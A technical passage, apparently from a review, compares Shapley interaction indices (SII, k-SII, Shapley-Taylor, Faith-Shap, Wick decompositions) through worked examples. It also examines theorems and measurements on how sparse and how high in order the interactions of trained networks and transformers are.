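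SII does not satisfy efficiency. For single variables it equals the Shapley value, and the three Shapley values add up to the full score of 3. The pairs add another 5.5, for a total of 8.5. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that this excess depends on the size of the underlying interactions, so there is no simple way to correct for it. In the passphrase example, where the score is 1 only if all twenty words are present, each of the 190 pairs has an SII of 1/19, so the pairs add up to 10. These values are suitable for measuring how strongly two words interact on average, but they are not shares of the score.

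### Three ways to make the numbers add up

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep SII for groups of the highest reported order and correct the smaller groups. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the order. Another common name is k-SII, which avoids confusion with the number of variables. At order two, the correction subtracts half of each pair's SII from both of its members:

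Φ₂(i) = φ(i) − ½ · Σ over all j ≠ i of SII({i,j}).

For "never" this gives 1 − ½ (5.5 − 0.5) = −1.5. Each further order k corrects the value of every group S smaller than k by adding the sum of SII over all groups of size k that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number B with index k − |S| (B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0 and so on). At order three, the corrected values for the three-word example equal its Harsanyi interactions.

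The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues leaves every group smaller than k with its Harsanyi interaction. Groups of exactly k variables receive an average over contexts:

ST(S) = (k/n) · Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of Δ(S, T) / C(n−1, |T|), for |S| = k.

The extra principle, the interaction distribution axiom, prevents an interaction among more than k variables from contributing to groups smaller than k. By symmetry and efficiency, the interaction is then split equally among the groups of size k inside it, so each of the three pairs gets 1 of the triple's 3 points. The name comes from the Taylor series because the values for smaller groups are the lower terms of an expansion around the blank input, and the values for groups of size k make up the remainder.

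Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, starts from the regression that Lundberg and Lee used for Shapley values. It keeps their weights and the requirement to be exact on the blank and full inputs, but adds a term for every group of up to k variables. The solution is

FS(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k+|S|) · C(k,|S|) · Σ over all T ⊃ S with |T| > k of [ C(|T|−1, k) / C(|T|+k−1, k+|S|) ] · I(T).

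Faith-Shap is the only index from a weighted regression of this kind that satisfies all four axioms. With k = 2, it adds half of a triple's effect to each pair within the triple and subtracts a sixth of the effect from each word. The 3 points therefore become +1.5 for each pair and −0.5 for each word, for a total of 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.

| Order-two explanation | never | fails | impress | never–fails | never–impress | fails–impress | Total |
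|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Harsanyi interactions | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| SII | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| k-SII | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Shapley-Taylor predicts the single-word scores exactly but is 1 point too high on each pair of words. Faith-Shap is off by half a point on each of these six states. Its total squared error is 1.5, compared with 3 for Shapley-Taylor and 9 for truncation.

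k-SII and Faith-Shap are identical with three variables but can differ with four or more. The difference is large in the passphrase example. The table shows each index's values at order two and the scores they predict when we keep only some of the twenty words. The true score is 0 in both cases.

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Prediction, 10 words kept | Prediction, 19 words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
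| k-SII | −0.45 | 0.053 | −2.13 | 0.45 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.086 | 0.014 | −0.21 | 0.81 |

All three correctly predict a score of 1 for the full phrase. But when half of the words are missing, k-SII is off by more than 2 points, twice the effect it should explain. Its corrections make the total correct, and nothing in its definition limits the error on other masked states.

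### Choosing between Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

At order two, the Shapley-Taylor value of a single variable is always the effect of that variable alone, which makes it easy to interpret. Tsai and colleagues argue that this makes the values for pairs unreliable. In one of their examples, eleven people work on a task that requires at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 units through friction. Since one person alone achieves nothing, Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and divides the whole payoff of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair receives +0.1, as if people worked better together. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to construct the example.

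Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote to argue for Shapley-Taylor over SII. With three voters, the score is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. SII is zero for every pair, although no voter can produce a score of 1 alone, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. By the formula above, Faith-Shap also gives each pair zero, and gives each voter 1/3. But its total squared error over the masked states is 2/3, half that of Shapley-Taylor. The pairs get zero because two voters have an interaction of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when the third is present, and these average to zero. In Faith-Shap, that zero is correct as part of a best fit, but it does not mean that the voters act independently.

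Both groups also tested their indices on film reviews. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model that was given only the first two sentences of each review. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each received a negative score, but the pair received +0.818. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similar effect of negation in "won't be disappointed". To save computation, they first selected the most influential words with a first-order method, then looked for interactions only among those. This search can miss words that matter only in combination, because a word whose interactions cancel can have a first-order value near zero.

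Given all 2ⁿ scores, the algorithm in *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes Faith-Shap for 20 variables in under ten seconds. For longer inputs, researchers estimate the indices from samples. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), for example, does this with tree-based stand-in models.

### When nothing is left over

The indices differ only in how they treat interactions above order k. If there are none, k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the Harsanyi interactions, and the choice between them makes no difference. Bordt and von Luxburg connect this case to generalized additive models, which statisticians use because they are easy to inspect. Such a model of order k is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k features:

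f(x) = Σ over all S with |S| ≤ k of f_S(x_S).

At order one, we can plot each feature's function as a curve and read the whole model off these plots.

An interaction I(S) is a number for one particular input. If v(S) never depends on the values of masked features and v(N) is the model's output, then computing I(S) for every input gives a function of the features in S, and the inversion formula writes any network as a sum of these functions. This sum is an additive model, usually with terms of very high order. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse, that every way of writing a function as such a sum is the Harsanyi decomposition for some value function. Choosing a value function therefore amounts to choosing one of the many ways to write the network as an additive model.

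If the network is an additive model of order k, an explanation of order k should recover it. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover it exactly, provided that masking replaces a feature with values drawn from the data independently of the remaining features. Each function f_S then changes only when its own features are masked, so no group of more than k features can have an interaction. The same reasoning applies when masking replaces a feature with a fixed neutral value.

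Recovery can fail if masking draws the missing values from cases that match the remaining features. For example, if two features are always equal and the model outputs the first, either one determines the output. The two then appear redundant and have a nonzero interaction, although the model never uses the second. With this kind of masking, the theorem requires the features to be statistically independent.

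For order one, the theorem means that Shapley values fully describe a model without interactions, even if each feature's effect is highly nonlinear. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model on census data and plotted one feature's Shapley values against the feature's value. The points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the points scattered widely because each Shapley value also included shares of interactions with other features.

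Raising the order of k-SII changes the values for smaller groups only if the model contains interactions of the new order or higher. We can therefore test a second-order explanation by computing the third-order one. If the values for single variables and pairs change, the second-order explanation included parts of larger interactions.

The test is harder when v is an average over data. Bordt and von Luxburg built one function with a single interaction among three features and another with a single interaction among seven. With enough samples, they estimated the three-feature interaction precisely. They could detect the seven-feature interaction but could not measure it precisely even with a million samples, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

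They also compared four kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets. Models without interactions were often nearly as accurate as the others, while the nearest-neighbor classifier had very high-order interactions and tended to be less accurate. That classifier is still easy to explain by showing the examples closest to the input. High-order interactions therefore rule out a short explanation in terms of masked features, but a short explanation of another kind may exist.

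### Unusual combinations instead of missing ones

All of these indices compare features that are present with features that are masked. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, a paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, instead compare the features of an input with what is typical in a dataset. For two features with values x and y, their interaction term is

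ω(x,y) = f(x,y) − E_Y f(x,Y) − E_X f(X,y) + 2 · E_X E_Y f(X,Y) − E_XY f(X,Y).

E_X E_Y is the average when X and Y come from two separately drawn examples, and E_XY is the average when both come from the same example. If the features are independent, the two averages are equal, and ω is the ordinary pair interaction with masked features filled in from the data. Otherwise, ω also subtracts the difference E_XY f − E_X E_Y f, which the paper calls the generalized covariance. When f is the product of x and y, the generalized covariance is the ordinary covariance.

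Suppose that half of the texts in a dataset contain both "New" and "York", the other half contain neither, and a model outputs 1 only if both words are present. If we mask words by deleting them, a text with both has a pair interaction of 1. The Wick decomposition instead starts from the average output, 1/2. "New" adds 1/4, because keeping it and drawing the presence or absence of "York" from a random text gives 1/2 on average, while drawing the two words from separate random texts gives 1/4. "York" adds another 1/4, which brings the sum to 1, so the interaction is 0. For a text with "New" but no "York", which never occurs in the data, the interaction is −1/2.

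This makes the method suitable for noticing when a model combines its inputs in a new way, and one proposed use is detecting unsafe behavior on unfamiliar inputs. It is less suitable for finding which combinations a model needs, because it assigns an interaction of zero to "New" and "York" in exactly the texts where the model needs both.

A companion method, the generalized cumulant decomposition, splits the model's average output over the dataset into terms, one for each way of dividing the features into blocks. Features in the same block come from the same example. In the "New York" case, the average of 1/2 is the sum of 1/4 from drawing the features separately and 1/4 from the generalized covariance. Ten features have 1,024 subsets but can be divided into blocks in 115,975 ways, so calculating every term takes even more computation than it does for Harsanyi interactions.

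In a post accompanying the paper, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris warn that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little computation: remove several parts together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each part alone. Deleting "never", "fails" and "impress" one at a time from the full phrase lowers the score by 4, 4 and 2 points, a total of 10, but deleting all three together lowers it by only 3. A mismatch like this proves that interactions exist but doesn't identify them. A match suggests there are none but doesn't prove it, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

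### What the sign of a pair's number means

Researchers often read a positive pair index as synergy, meaning that two variables achieve more together than separately, and a negative one as redundancy. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), for example, defines the terms this way. This reading is hard to apply to the three-word example, where the pair "fails" and "impress" has a Harsanyi interaction of −1, a Shapley-Taylor index of 0 and a Faith-Shap index of 0.5. The indices differ because the two words partly cancel when "never" is missing and reinforce each other when it is present, and each index weights these two contexts differently.

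Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that no single signed number per pair can separate the different kinds of interaction. Their proof uses three-way XOR, a model that reads three bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Masking a bit replaces it with a random one, so if any bit is masked, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and averages 1/2. Every interaction of order one or two is therefore zero, while the interaction of all three bits is +1/2 when the unmasked output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0.

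SII assigns half of this to each pair, giving +1/4 or −1/4. According to the usual reading, the bits are synergistic on half of the inputs and redundant on the other half, although the model performs the same computation on every input. Aghilar and colleagues also prove that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap return zero for every pair, which they describe as erasing the interaction. That result holds only if these indices also include triples, in which case the triple's value contains the whole effect. If the explanation stops at order two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives ±1/4.

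They propose replacing the single number with three, all based on how much a variable reduces the model's prediction error when added to each possible set of other variables. Uniqueness is the smallest such reduction. Redundancy is the reduction the variable achieves alone minus this minimum, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the one it achieves alone. Each bit of the three-way XOR has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. For pairs, they report the strongest positive and the strongest negative interaction in any context. Applying this to the scores of the three-word example gives "fails" and "impress" a synergy of 2 and a redundancy of 1, which is more informative than their average interaction of 0.5.

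Part of this improvement comes from explaining the prediction error instead of the output. The error falls from 1/2 to 0 once all three bits are known, whether the correct answer is 0 or 1. SII computed for the reduction in error would be +1/4 for every pair on every input, so its sign would no longer flip.

The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues state that it shows an exact failure on one function, not an impossibility result for all data. Bordt and von Luxburg's theory also partly answers it, because a third-order explanation recovers the three-way XOR exactly. The error at order two is easy to miss because the best second-order fit explains 86 percent of the variance over the eight masked states, even though no two bits interact by themselves. Raising the order to three reveals the error, since the values assigned to pairs drop to zero.

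The three-number profile shows that a variable depends on others but not how many, since a bit in a two-way XOR also has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. The paper reports that, in tests on trained networks, its measure recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as the signed pair indices, with a similar factor for SII. By the paper's own theorem, the factor for SII should be two, because SII should return 1/4 where the new measure returns 1/2. The much larger measured factor probably depends on how the comparison combines positive and negative values across inputs. The sign flip in the proof is better evidence than this factor against reading a pair's number as a type of interaction.

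## Theorems on when trained networks have few interactions

Researchers would not have to choose between interaction indices if they knew that a network had no interactions above the order they report. They cannot establish this from algebra alone, because any table of 2ⁿ scores has a Harsanyi decomposition, and in a table of random scores practically every interaction is nonzero. A theorem that trained networks have few interactions must therefore assume some property that distinguishes their scores from random ones.

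One group of researchers derives a limit on the number of salient interactions from the average score at each level of masking. Others show that the transformer, the architecture of current language models, has difficulty learning functions that are sensitive to many inputs at once.

### Three conditions on the scores

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved the first theorem about masking. They work with ū(m), the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masked states that keep exactly m of the n variables, and they assume three things:

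- No high orders: I(S) = 0 for every set S of more than M variables.
- Monotonicity: ū(m) never falls as m grows.
- Limited decline: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

The exponent p sets how fast the average score may fall as more variables are masked. When only a tenth of the variables are kept, the average score must be at least a tenth of the full score if p = 1, and at least a hundredth if p = 2.

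Ren and colleagues consider these conditions common in practice. They regard an interaction among 100 variables as an overfitted pattern, since masking any one of them would remove it. They also expect a well-trained classifier to work on partly hidden objects, so its confidence should rise as more of the object is visible, without collapsing when parts are masked. On this view, the task produces sparse interactions regardless of the network's architecture.

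Ordinary text can violate the second condition. For "never fails to impress", the average ū is 0, −1/3, −1/3 and 3 when zero, one, two and three words are kept. It first drops below its value for the blank input because "never" and "fails" are both negative on their own.

### From average scores to a count

Let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of order k. A random state that keeps m of the n variables contains any given set of k variables with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

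ū(m) = Σ over k from 1 to M of [ C(m,k) / C(n,k) ] · A(k).

In the three-word example, the sums are −1, 1 and 3, so the average with two words kept is ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 1 = −1/3, as before.

The other two conditions bound these averages. Limited decline with m′ = 1 gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), and monotonicity gives ū(m) ≥ 0. The states that keep n, n − 1, …, n − M variables provide M + 1 constraints on only M unknown sums. Ren and colleagues conclude that each A(k) is at most of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the sums.

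A small sum does not yet mean few interactions, because positive and negative effects can cancel. The cancellation coefficient η(k) measures how much survives: it is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values |I(S)| at order k. If R(k) is the number of order-k interactions with an absolute value of at least τ, then

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

The pairs in the example have interactions of 4, −2 and −1. Their sum is 1 and their absolute values add up to 7, so η(2) is 1/7. For a threshold of 1.5, the bound is 7/1.5, or about 4.7. Two pairs reach the threshold in absolute value. Without the correction for cancellation, the bound would be 1/1.5, or about 0.7, which would wrongly exclude both.

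Ren and colleagues point out that the bound stays far below the number of possible interactions unless η(k) is exponentially small. It would be that small if the interactions had random signs. If the 252 interactions of order five among ten variables all had the same size and random signs, η(5) would typically be about 0.05. For the 184,756 interactions of order ten among twenty variables, η(10) would be about 0.002. For the bound to stay low, then, the signs within an order must be far from random, or there must be few notable interactions in the first place.

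### The check on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three older language models, using 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Each model predicted the next word of a passage. They masked combinations of ten meaningful words, which gives 1,024 states, and left the other words in place. They called an interaction salient if it was larger than 5 percent of the largest one.

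| Model | Inputs with monotonic averages | Salient interactions, mean | Upper bound, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

The exponent p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. The bounds are roughly six to seven times the actual counts, but still well below 1,024. Inputs that violated monotonicity had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but this is still a small fraction of the total, so sparsity does not require monotonicity.

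Ren and colleagues discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the", and those where the full input raised the score by less than a set amount, so the remaining inputs were not a random sample of the models' behavior. Before counting interactions, they also adjusted each score by up to 4 percent of the difference between the scores for the full and blank inputs, choosing the adjustments that made the interactions sparsest. The adjustments were meant to remove noise, but an interaction of order ten adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so they can change it by up to 41 times that difference.

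The comparison with the bound is also a weak test of the theorem. With the measured A(k) and η(k), the right-hand side becomes the total size of the order-k interactions divided by τ. No function can exceed that limit, whether or not it meets the three conditions.

### What the first condition contributes

The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that high-order interactions are absent. This assumption alone greatly limits the number of possible interactions. If none exceeds order three, 1,000 variables have about 167 million possible interactions instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The other conditions reduce the number further. The averages ū(m) form a polynomial of degree at most M, and a low-degree polynomial that stays within a band at many points cannot change direction sharply. As n grows with M fixed, each A(k) therefore grows no faster than n^p, apart from a factor that depends on M. With p = 1.5,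 n^p is about 32,000 for 1,000 variables.

The experiments were far from that situation. They set M = 9 with n = 10, so the first condition excluded a single interaction, the one among all ten words. With so little excluded, the three conditions allow a great many salient interactions. Suppose a score depends only on how many of ten words are visible. It is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for zero to four words, 4.72 for five, and 5 for six or more. This is a model that becomes confident after about half of the words and then stays confident. It satisfies monotonicity, and limited decline with p = 1, but it has these interactions:

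| Order | Number of interactions | Effect of each | Sum A(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 252 | −0.28 | −70 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.67 | 140 |
| 7 | 120 | −0.83 | −100 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.56 | 25 |
| all others | 386 | 0 | 0 |

By the 5 percent rule, 637 of the 1,023 interactions are salient, and interactions of the same order do not cancel each other. The theorem still holds, but only because δ rises to about 1.15, which more than doubles the exponent. Since δ depends on the sums that the theorem is supposed to limit, the conditions do not guarantee sparsity for ten variables.

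As evidence for the first condition, Ren and colleagues show that high-order interactions in the three language models were close to zero. They measured this after removing noise and assigning part of each score to a second kind of interaction, and both steps tend to shrink high-order interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a later paper on fine-tuning, also adopts the three conditions and then measures sparsity.

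### The 2026 version

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, drop the assumption about high orders. They keep monotonicity and replace limited decline with smoothness. With v̄(k) for the average score when k variables are kept, smoothness requires

| v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k) | ≤ C/n.

The scores are scaled so that the blank input scores 0 and the full input at most 1. The average gain per variable is therefore at most 1/n, and C = 1 allows the gain to change by up to 1/n from one variable to the next. This limit excludes some scores that depend on a single high-order interaction. For example, a ten-word passphrase scores 0 until the last word appears and then 1, so its second difference is 1, ten times the limit of 1/10.

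Their explanations also contain OR interactions, which count towards the score when at least one member of the set is present. Explaining the tiger with twenty striped patches, any of which is sufficient, then takes one OR interaction instead of more than a million Harsanyi interactions. But there are now 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible effects and only 2ⁿ scores, so many decompositions fit. Among those that reproduce every score to within a tolerance ε, Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total absolute effect.

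They bound the number of interactions larger than ε by

U = M/(ηε).

Here M is the smallest total that the absolute order sums |A(k)|, for AND and OR together, can have while matching the averages v̄(0), …, v̄(n) to within ε. Earlier, M stood for a maximum order. The coefficient η plays the same role as before, but for all orders at once. It is the total of the absolute order sums divided by the total of the absolute individual effects.

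To see how large M usually is, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that satisfy both criteria, for each choice of n, C and ε, and reported the 95th percentile of M. The averages of trained networks may follow a different distribution from these random sequences. The bound is strict for a decomposition whose order sums reach the minimum M, but the decomposition fitted to explain a network minimizes the individual effects instead, so its order sums can be larger.

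η was measured, not derived. Its mean was 0.376 for language models, where it exceeded 0.1 on 96.6 percent of inputs, and 0.247 for image networks, where it exceeded 0.1 on 86.9 percent. The bound varies considerably with η. If the full input scores 1 and ε is 0.02, M is at least 0.98, because the effects must add up to the full score. The bound is then at least 130 interactions for η = 0.376, 198 for η = 0.247 and 490 for η = 0.1, out of 2,048 possible effects with ten variables. The models' measured averages were lower, between about 10 and 79 interactions.

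Without a limit on cancellation, the two criteria would not restrict the number of interactions. Suppose each of ten words adds 0.1 to a score, so the averages rise in a straight line. If half of the 210 sets of four words are then given an interaction of +0.1 and the other half −0.1, no average changes. The score is as monotonic and smooth as before, but it has 220 salient interactions instead of 10. Only η reflects the difference, falling from 1 to 0.045.

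Calculating η requires the size of every interaction, and anyone who has those sizes can count the salient interactions directly, so the bound saves no work on a new input. A high η can also result from sparsity, since an order with only one notable interaction has nothing to cancel it. The theorem reduces the question of why interactions are sparse to why they cancel so little, which is still open.

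### Noise, parity, OR and periodic scores

Ren and colleagues list several cases in which their conditions fail and interactions are not sparse. The first is noise. If every masked state's score contains independent noise, an interaction of order k combines 2^k noise terms, so the standard deviation of its noise is 2^(k/2) times that of a single score. Noise of 0.01 in each score becomes 0.32 in an interaction of order ten. A measured high-order interaction can therefore be an artifact, which justifies removing noise before counting interactions.

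Parity is the most extreme case. Suppose the score is +1 when an odd number of variables are visible and −1 when the number is even. Every interaction of order k then has size 2^k. With ten variables, the interaction among all of them is −1,024, even though every score is +1 or −1. All the variance is at order ten, so the best fit of any lower order explains none of it.

Ren and colleagues also trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten digits contains an odd number of ones. It reached 100 percent accuracy on its 1,000 training strings, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. A bound of 10^9.9, or about eight billion, is useless when there are only 1,023 interactions.

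High-order OR relationships are another exception, for instance when any one of many blue patches is enough to recognize the sky. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such a relationship as one concept and removing it before the decomposition. Similarly, the 2026 version includes OR terms from the start.

Their last exception, periodic outputs, depends on the size of the inputs. Take v(S) = sin(Σ xᵢ), where the sum runs over the visible variables. The magnitude of an interaction is at most the product of 2|sin(xᵢ/2)| over its variables. If every xᵢ is 0.1, each additional variable reduces this limit by a factor of about ten, and a low-order approximation works well. If every xᵢ is π/2, each additional variable increases the limit by a factor of about 1.41, and the interaction of order ten is −32.

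### Sensitivity and the order of a function

Parity is also central to research on what transformers can learn, which developed independently of the work on interactions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies functions of n bits that output +1 or −1. A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. It is n for parity, 1 for a function that returns the first bit, and about 0.8√n for a majority vote.

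Average sensitivity is closely related to the order of interactions. In terms of the Fourier coefficients c(S),

average sensitivity = Σ over all S of |S| · c(S)².

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) contains the same identity under the name total influence. Dividing total influence by the variance gives the function's average order, weighted by each order's share of the variance. The three-word example has an average order of 1.84. If the average order is 1.5, orders three and above can account for at most a quarter of the variance, because all the rest is at order one or higher, so a second-order fit has an R² of at least 75 percent. The fit is often much better than this bound guarantees. For example, a majority vote among about 100 voters has an average order of 8, but a first-order fit explains about 64 percent of its variance.

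Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer must be fragile if it computes a very sensitive function, meaning one whose output changes when almost any single input bit is flipped. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit of a long n-bit input normally changes the result by only about 1/n. To let each bit change the output substantially, the network has to amplify these small differences. It can do this through layer normalization, which divides a vector of activations by its standard deviation, if that deviation is close to zero. But then a slight change in the network's parameters alters the deviation and destroys the amplification.

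Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the expected squared change in the output after a tiny random shift of the parameters. For very long inputs, the bound is the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity the bound is close to 1, about the squared change that replacing every output with zero would cause. For a majority vote or the first bit it is zero, so the theorem predicts no fragility.

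In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs grew longer. Solutions for less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude more stable. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function and used them to predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had already reported that transformers learn functions of increasing sensitivity during training. When fitted to random labels, they ended at a much lower sensitivity than LSTMs, an older type of network. Sensitivity also increased gradually on two film-review datasets, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to artificial bitstrings. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), this bias toward low sensitivity can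 prevent transformers from finding the correct function when the input features are noisy.

### Can a transformer represent parity?

Transformers have difficulty with parity mostly because it is hard to learn. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most about √n on inputs of length n, so it cannot compute parity for long inputs. They also construct a four-layer transformer without layer normalization that computes parity at every length.

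The limits for a single layer also depend on its size. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, shows that for a layer to compute parity, the number of attention heads multiplied by the complexity of the function that processes their output must grow with the number of bits. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. Twelve heads in one layer are therefore enough for an interaction among all ten words of a typical experiment, so the architecture does not rule out high-order interactions on inputs that short.

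Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, ask instead what a transformer with random parameters computes. They prove that, for long enough inputs, it almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity and the function that returns the first bit have no such inputs, so random initialization practically never produces either. Yet the first-bit function is purely first-order, and transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths.

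The qualification "long enough" therefore matters. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the theorem would guarantee about n⁵⁹ of these insensitive inputs, which is more than the total number of possible inputs when n is below roughly 535 bits.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of transformers with experiments. Parity was too hard for small transformers trained on it, for transformers tested on longer inputs than they were trained on, and for five pretrained language models without step-by-step reasoning. The sensitivity theory made predictions for 9 of the 19 tasks, and 6 of them matched the results for small transformers. The other three tasks, which included binary addition, were ones the theory did not classify as hard but the transformers failed to learn. The small transformers did learn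 the parity of a few fixed positions in a longer input, which is an interaction among all of those positions.

These results make it unlikely that a transformer's answer depends on the parity of a whole long prompt, but they do not limit interactions to two or three words. They also do not apply directly to masked prompts, because they assume the same two symbols at every position. A masked prompt resembles a bitstring in that each word is either present or masked, but each position has its own pair of tokens.

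A function can also have low sensitivity without having low Harsanyi order. The twenty-word passphrase has only one interaction, of order twenty, yet its average sensitivity is about 0.00004 because almost no single change affects the score. A preference for insensitive functions therefore does not justify assuming that interactions above order M are zero.

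## Exhaustive measurements on inputs with about ten variables

The theorems assume either that high-order interactions are absent or that interactions of opposite sign cancel only partly, so much still has to be measured. On an input with only ten variables, researchers need neither assumption, because they can run the network on all 1,024 masked states and calculate every interaction.

### Running every masked state

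Zhang and colleagues made such measurements on language models, image classifiers and a network for 3D shapes. The language models were Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Phi-4, and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on the full model's outputs. The researchers picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand in each of 100 sentences on topics such as monetary policy and public health. They masked a word or phrase by replacing the embedding vectors of its tokens with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. The score was the log odds of the model's predicted next token.

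For the image classifiers, they masked internal features instead of pixels. They divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks, used the ten with the highest average activation as variables, and never masked the other 15. For PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes from clouds of points, the variables were nine parts of a motorbike, such as the seat and the front wheel. They masked a part by moving its points to the center of the cloud.

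The study used 1,000 images, which at ten variables takes about a million runs. At twenty variables it would take about a billion.

### Adding OR terms

Harsanyi interactions need extra terms to describe redundant evidence. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Representing this redundancy takes three Harsanyi interactions but only one OR interaction, which counts once if at least one of the words is present.

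An OR interaction is a Harsanyi interaction with the roles of "present" and "masked" exchanged. If v_or is the part of the score that OR terms should explain, then

I_or(S) = − Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_or(N∖T).

The ordinary formula, applied to the rest of the score, gives the AND terms. The difficulty is deciding which part of the score belongs to which kind. Chen and colleagues write the split as

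v_and(T) = ½ v(T) + γ(T) and v_or(T) = ½ v(T) − γ(T),

with one free number γ(T) for each masked state. Every choice of these numbers reproduces the scores exactly, so the fitting procedure looks for the one with the smallest total absolute effect. Penalizing absolute values, as the statistical method called lasso does, tends to push many small effects to exactly zero.

We can solve this problem by hand for "never fails to impress". Harsanyi interactions alone need seven terms, with absolute values that add up to 15. The sparsest combination of AND and OR terms has five, with a total of 9:

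| Kind | Words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AND | never, fails | 2 |
| AND | never, fails, impress | 2 |
| OR | never, fails | −3 |
| OR | never, impress | 1 |
| OR | never, fails, impress | 1 |

If only "fails" is visible, the first and third OR terms apply and give the correct score, −3 + 1 = −2. The eight scores are the same as before, but no single-word (order-one) effects remain, whereas they made up a third of the total absolute effect (5 out of 15) among the Harsanyi interactions. How much of a score is "low-order" therefore depends partly on whether OR terms are allowed.

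The sparsest split may also not be unique. Chen and colleagues fitted the same sentence and the same BERT model twice, from different starting values of γ, and kept the 100 largest interactions of each kind. The two lists overlapped by 21 percent, whereas two random lists of that length would overlap by about 10 percent with ten variables. The total absolute effect is a convex function of γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. Although Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different local minima, this means that either several splits were equally sparse or the runs stopped too early. A list of 100 probably also includes many interactions too small to rank reliably, so the largest few may be more stable than the 21 percent suggests.

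The remedy is to fit several models together. For each set of variables, the penalty falls mainly on the largest effect among the models, so once one model has a strong interaction, the others can have the same one with little added penalty. This increases the number of shared interactions and slightly reduces sparsity.

### How many interactions are salient

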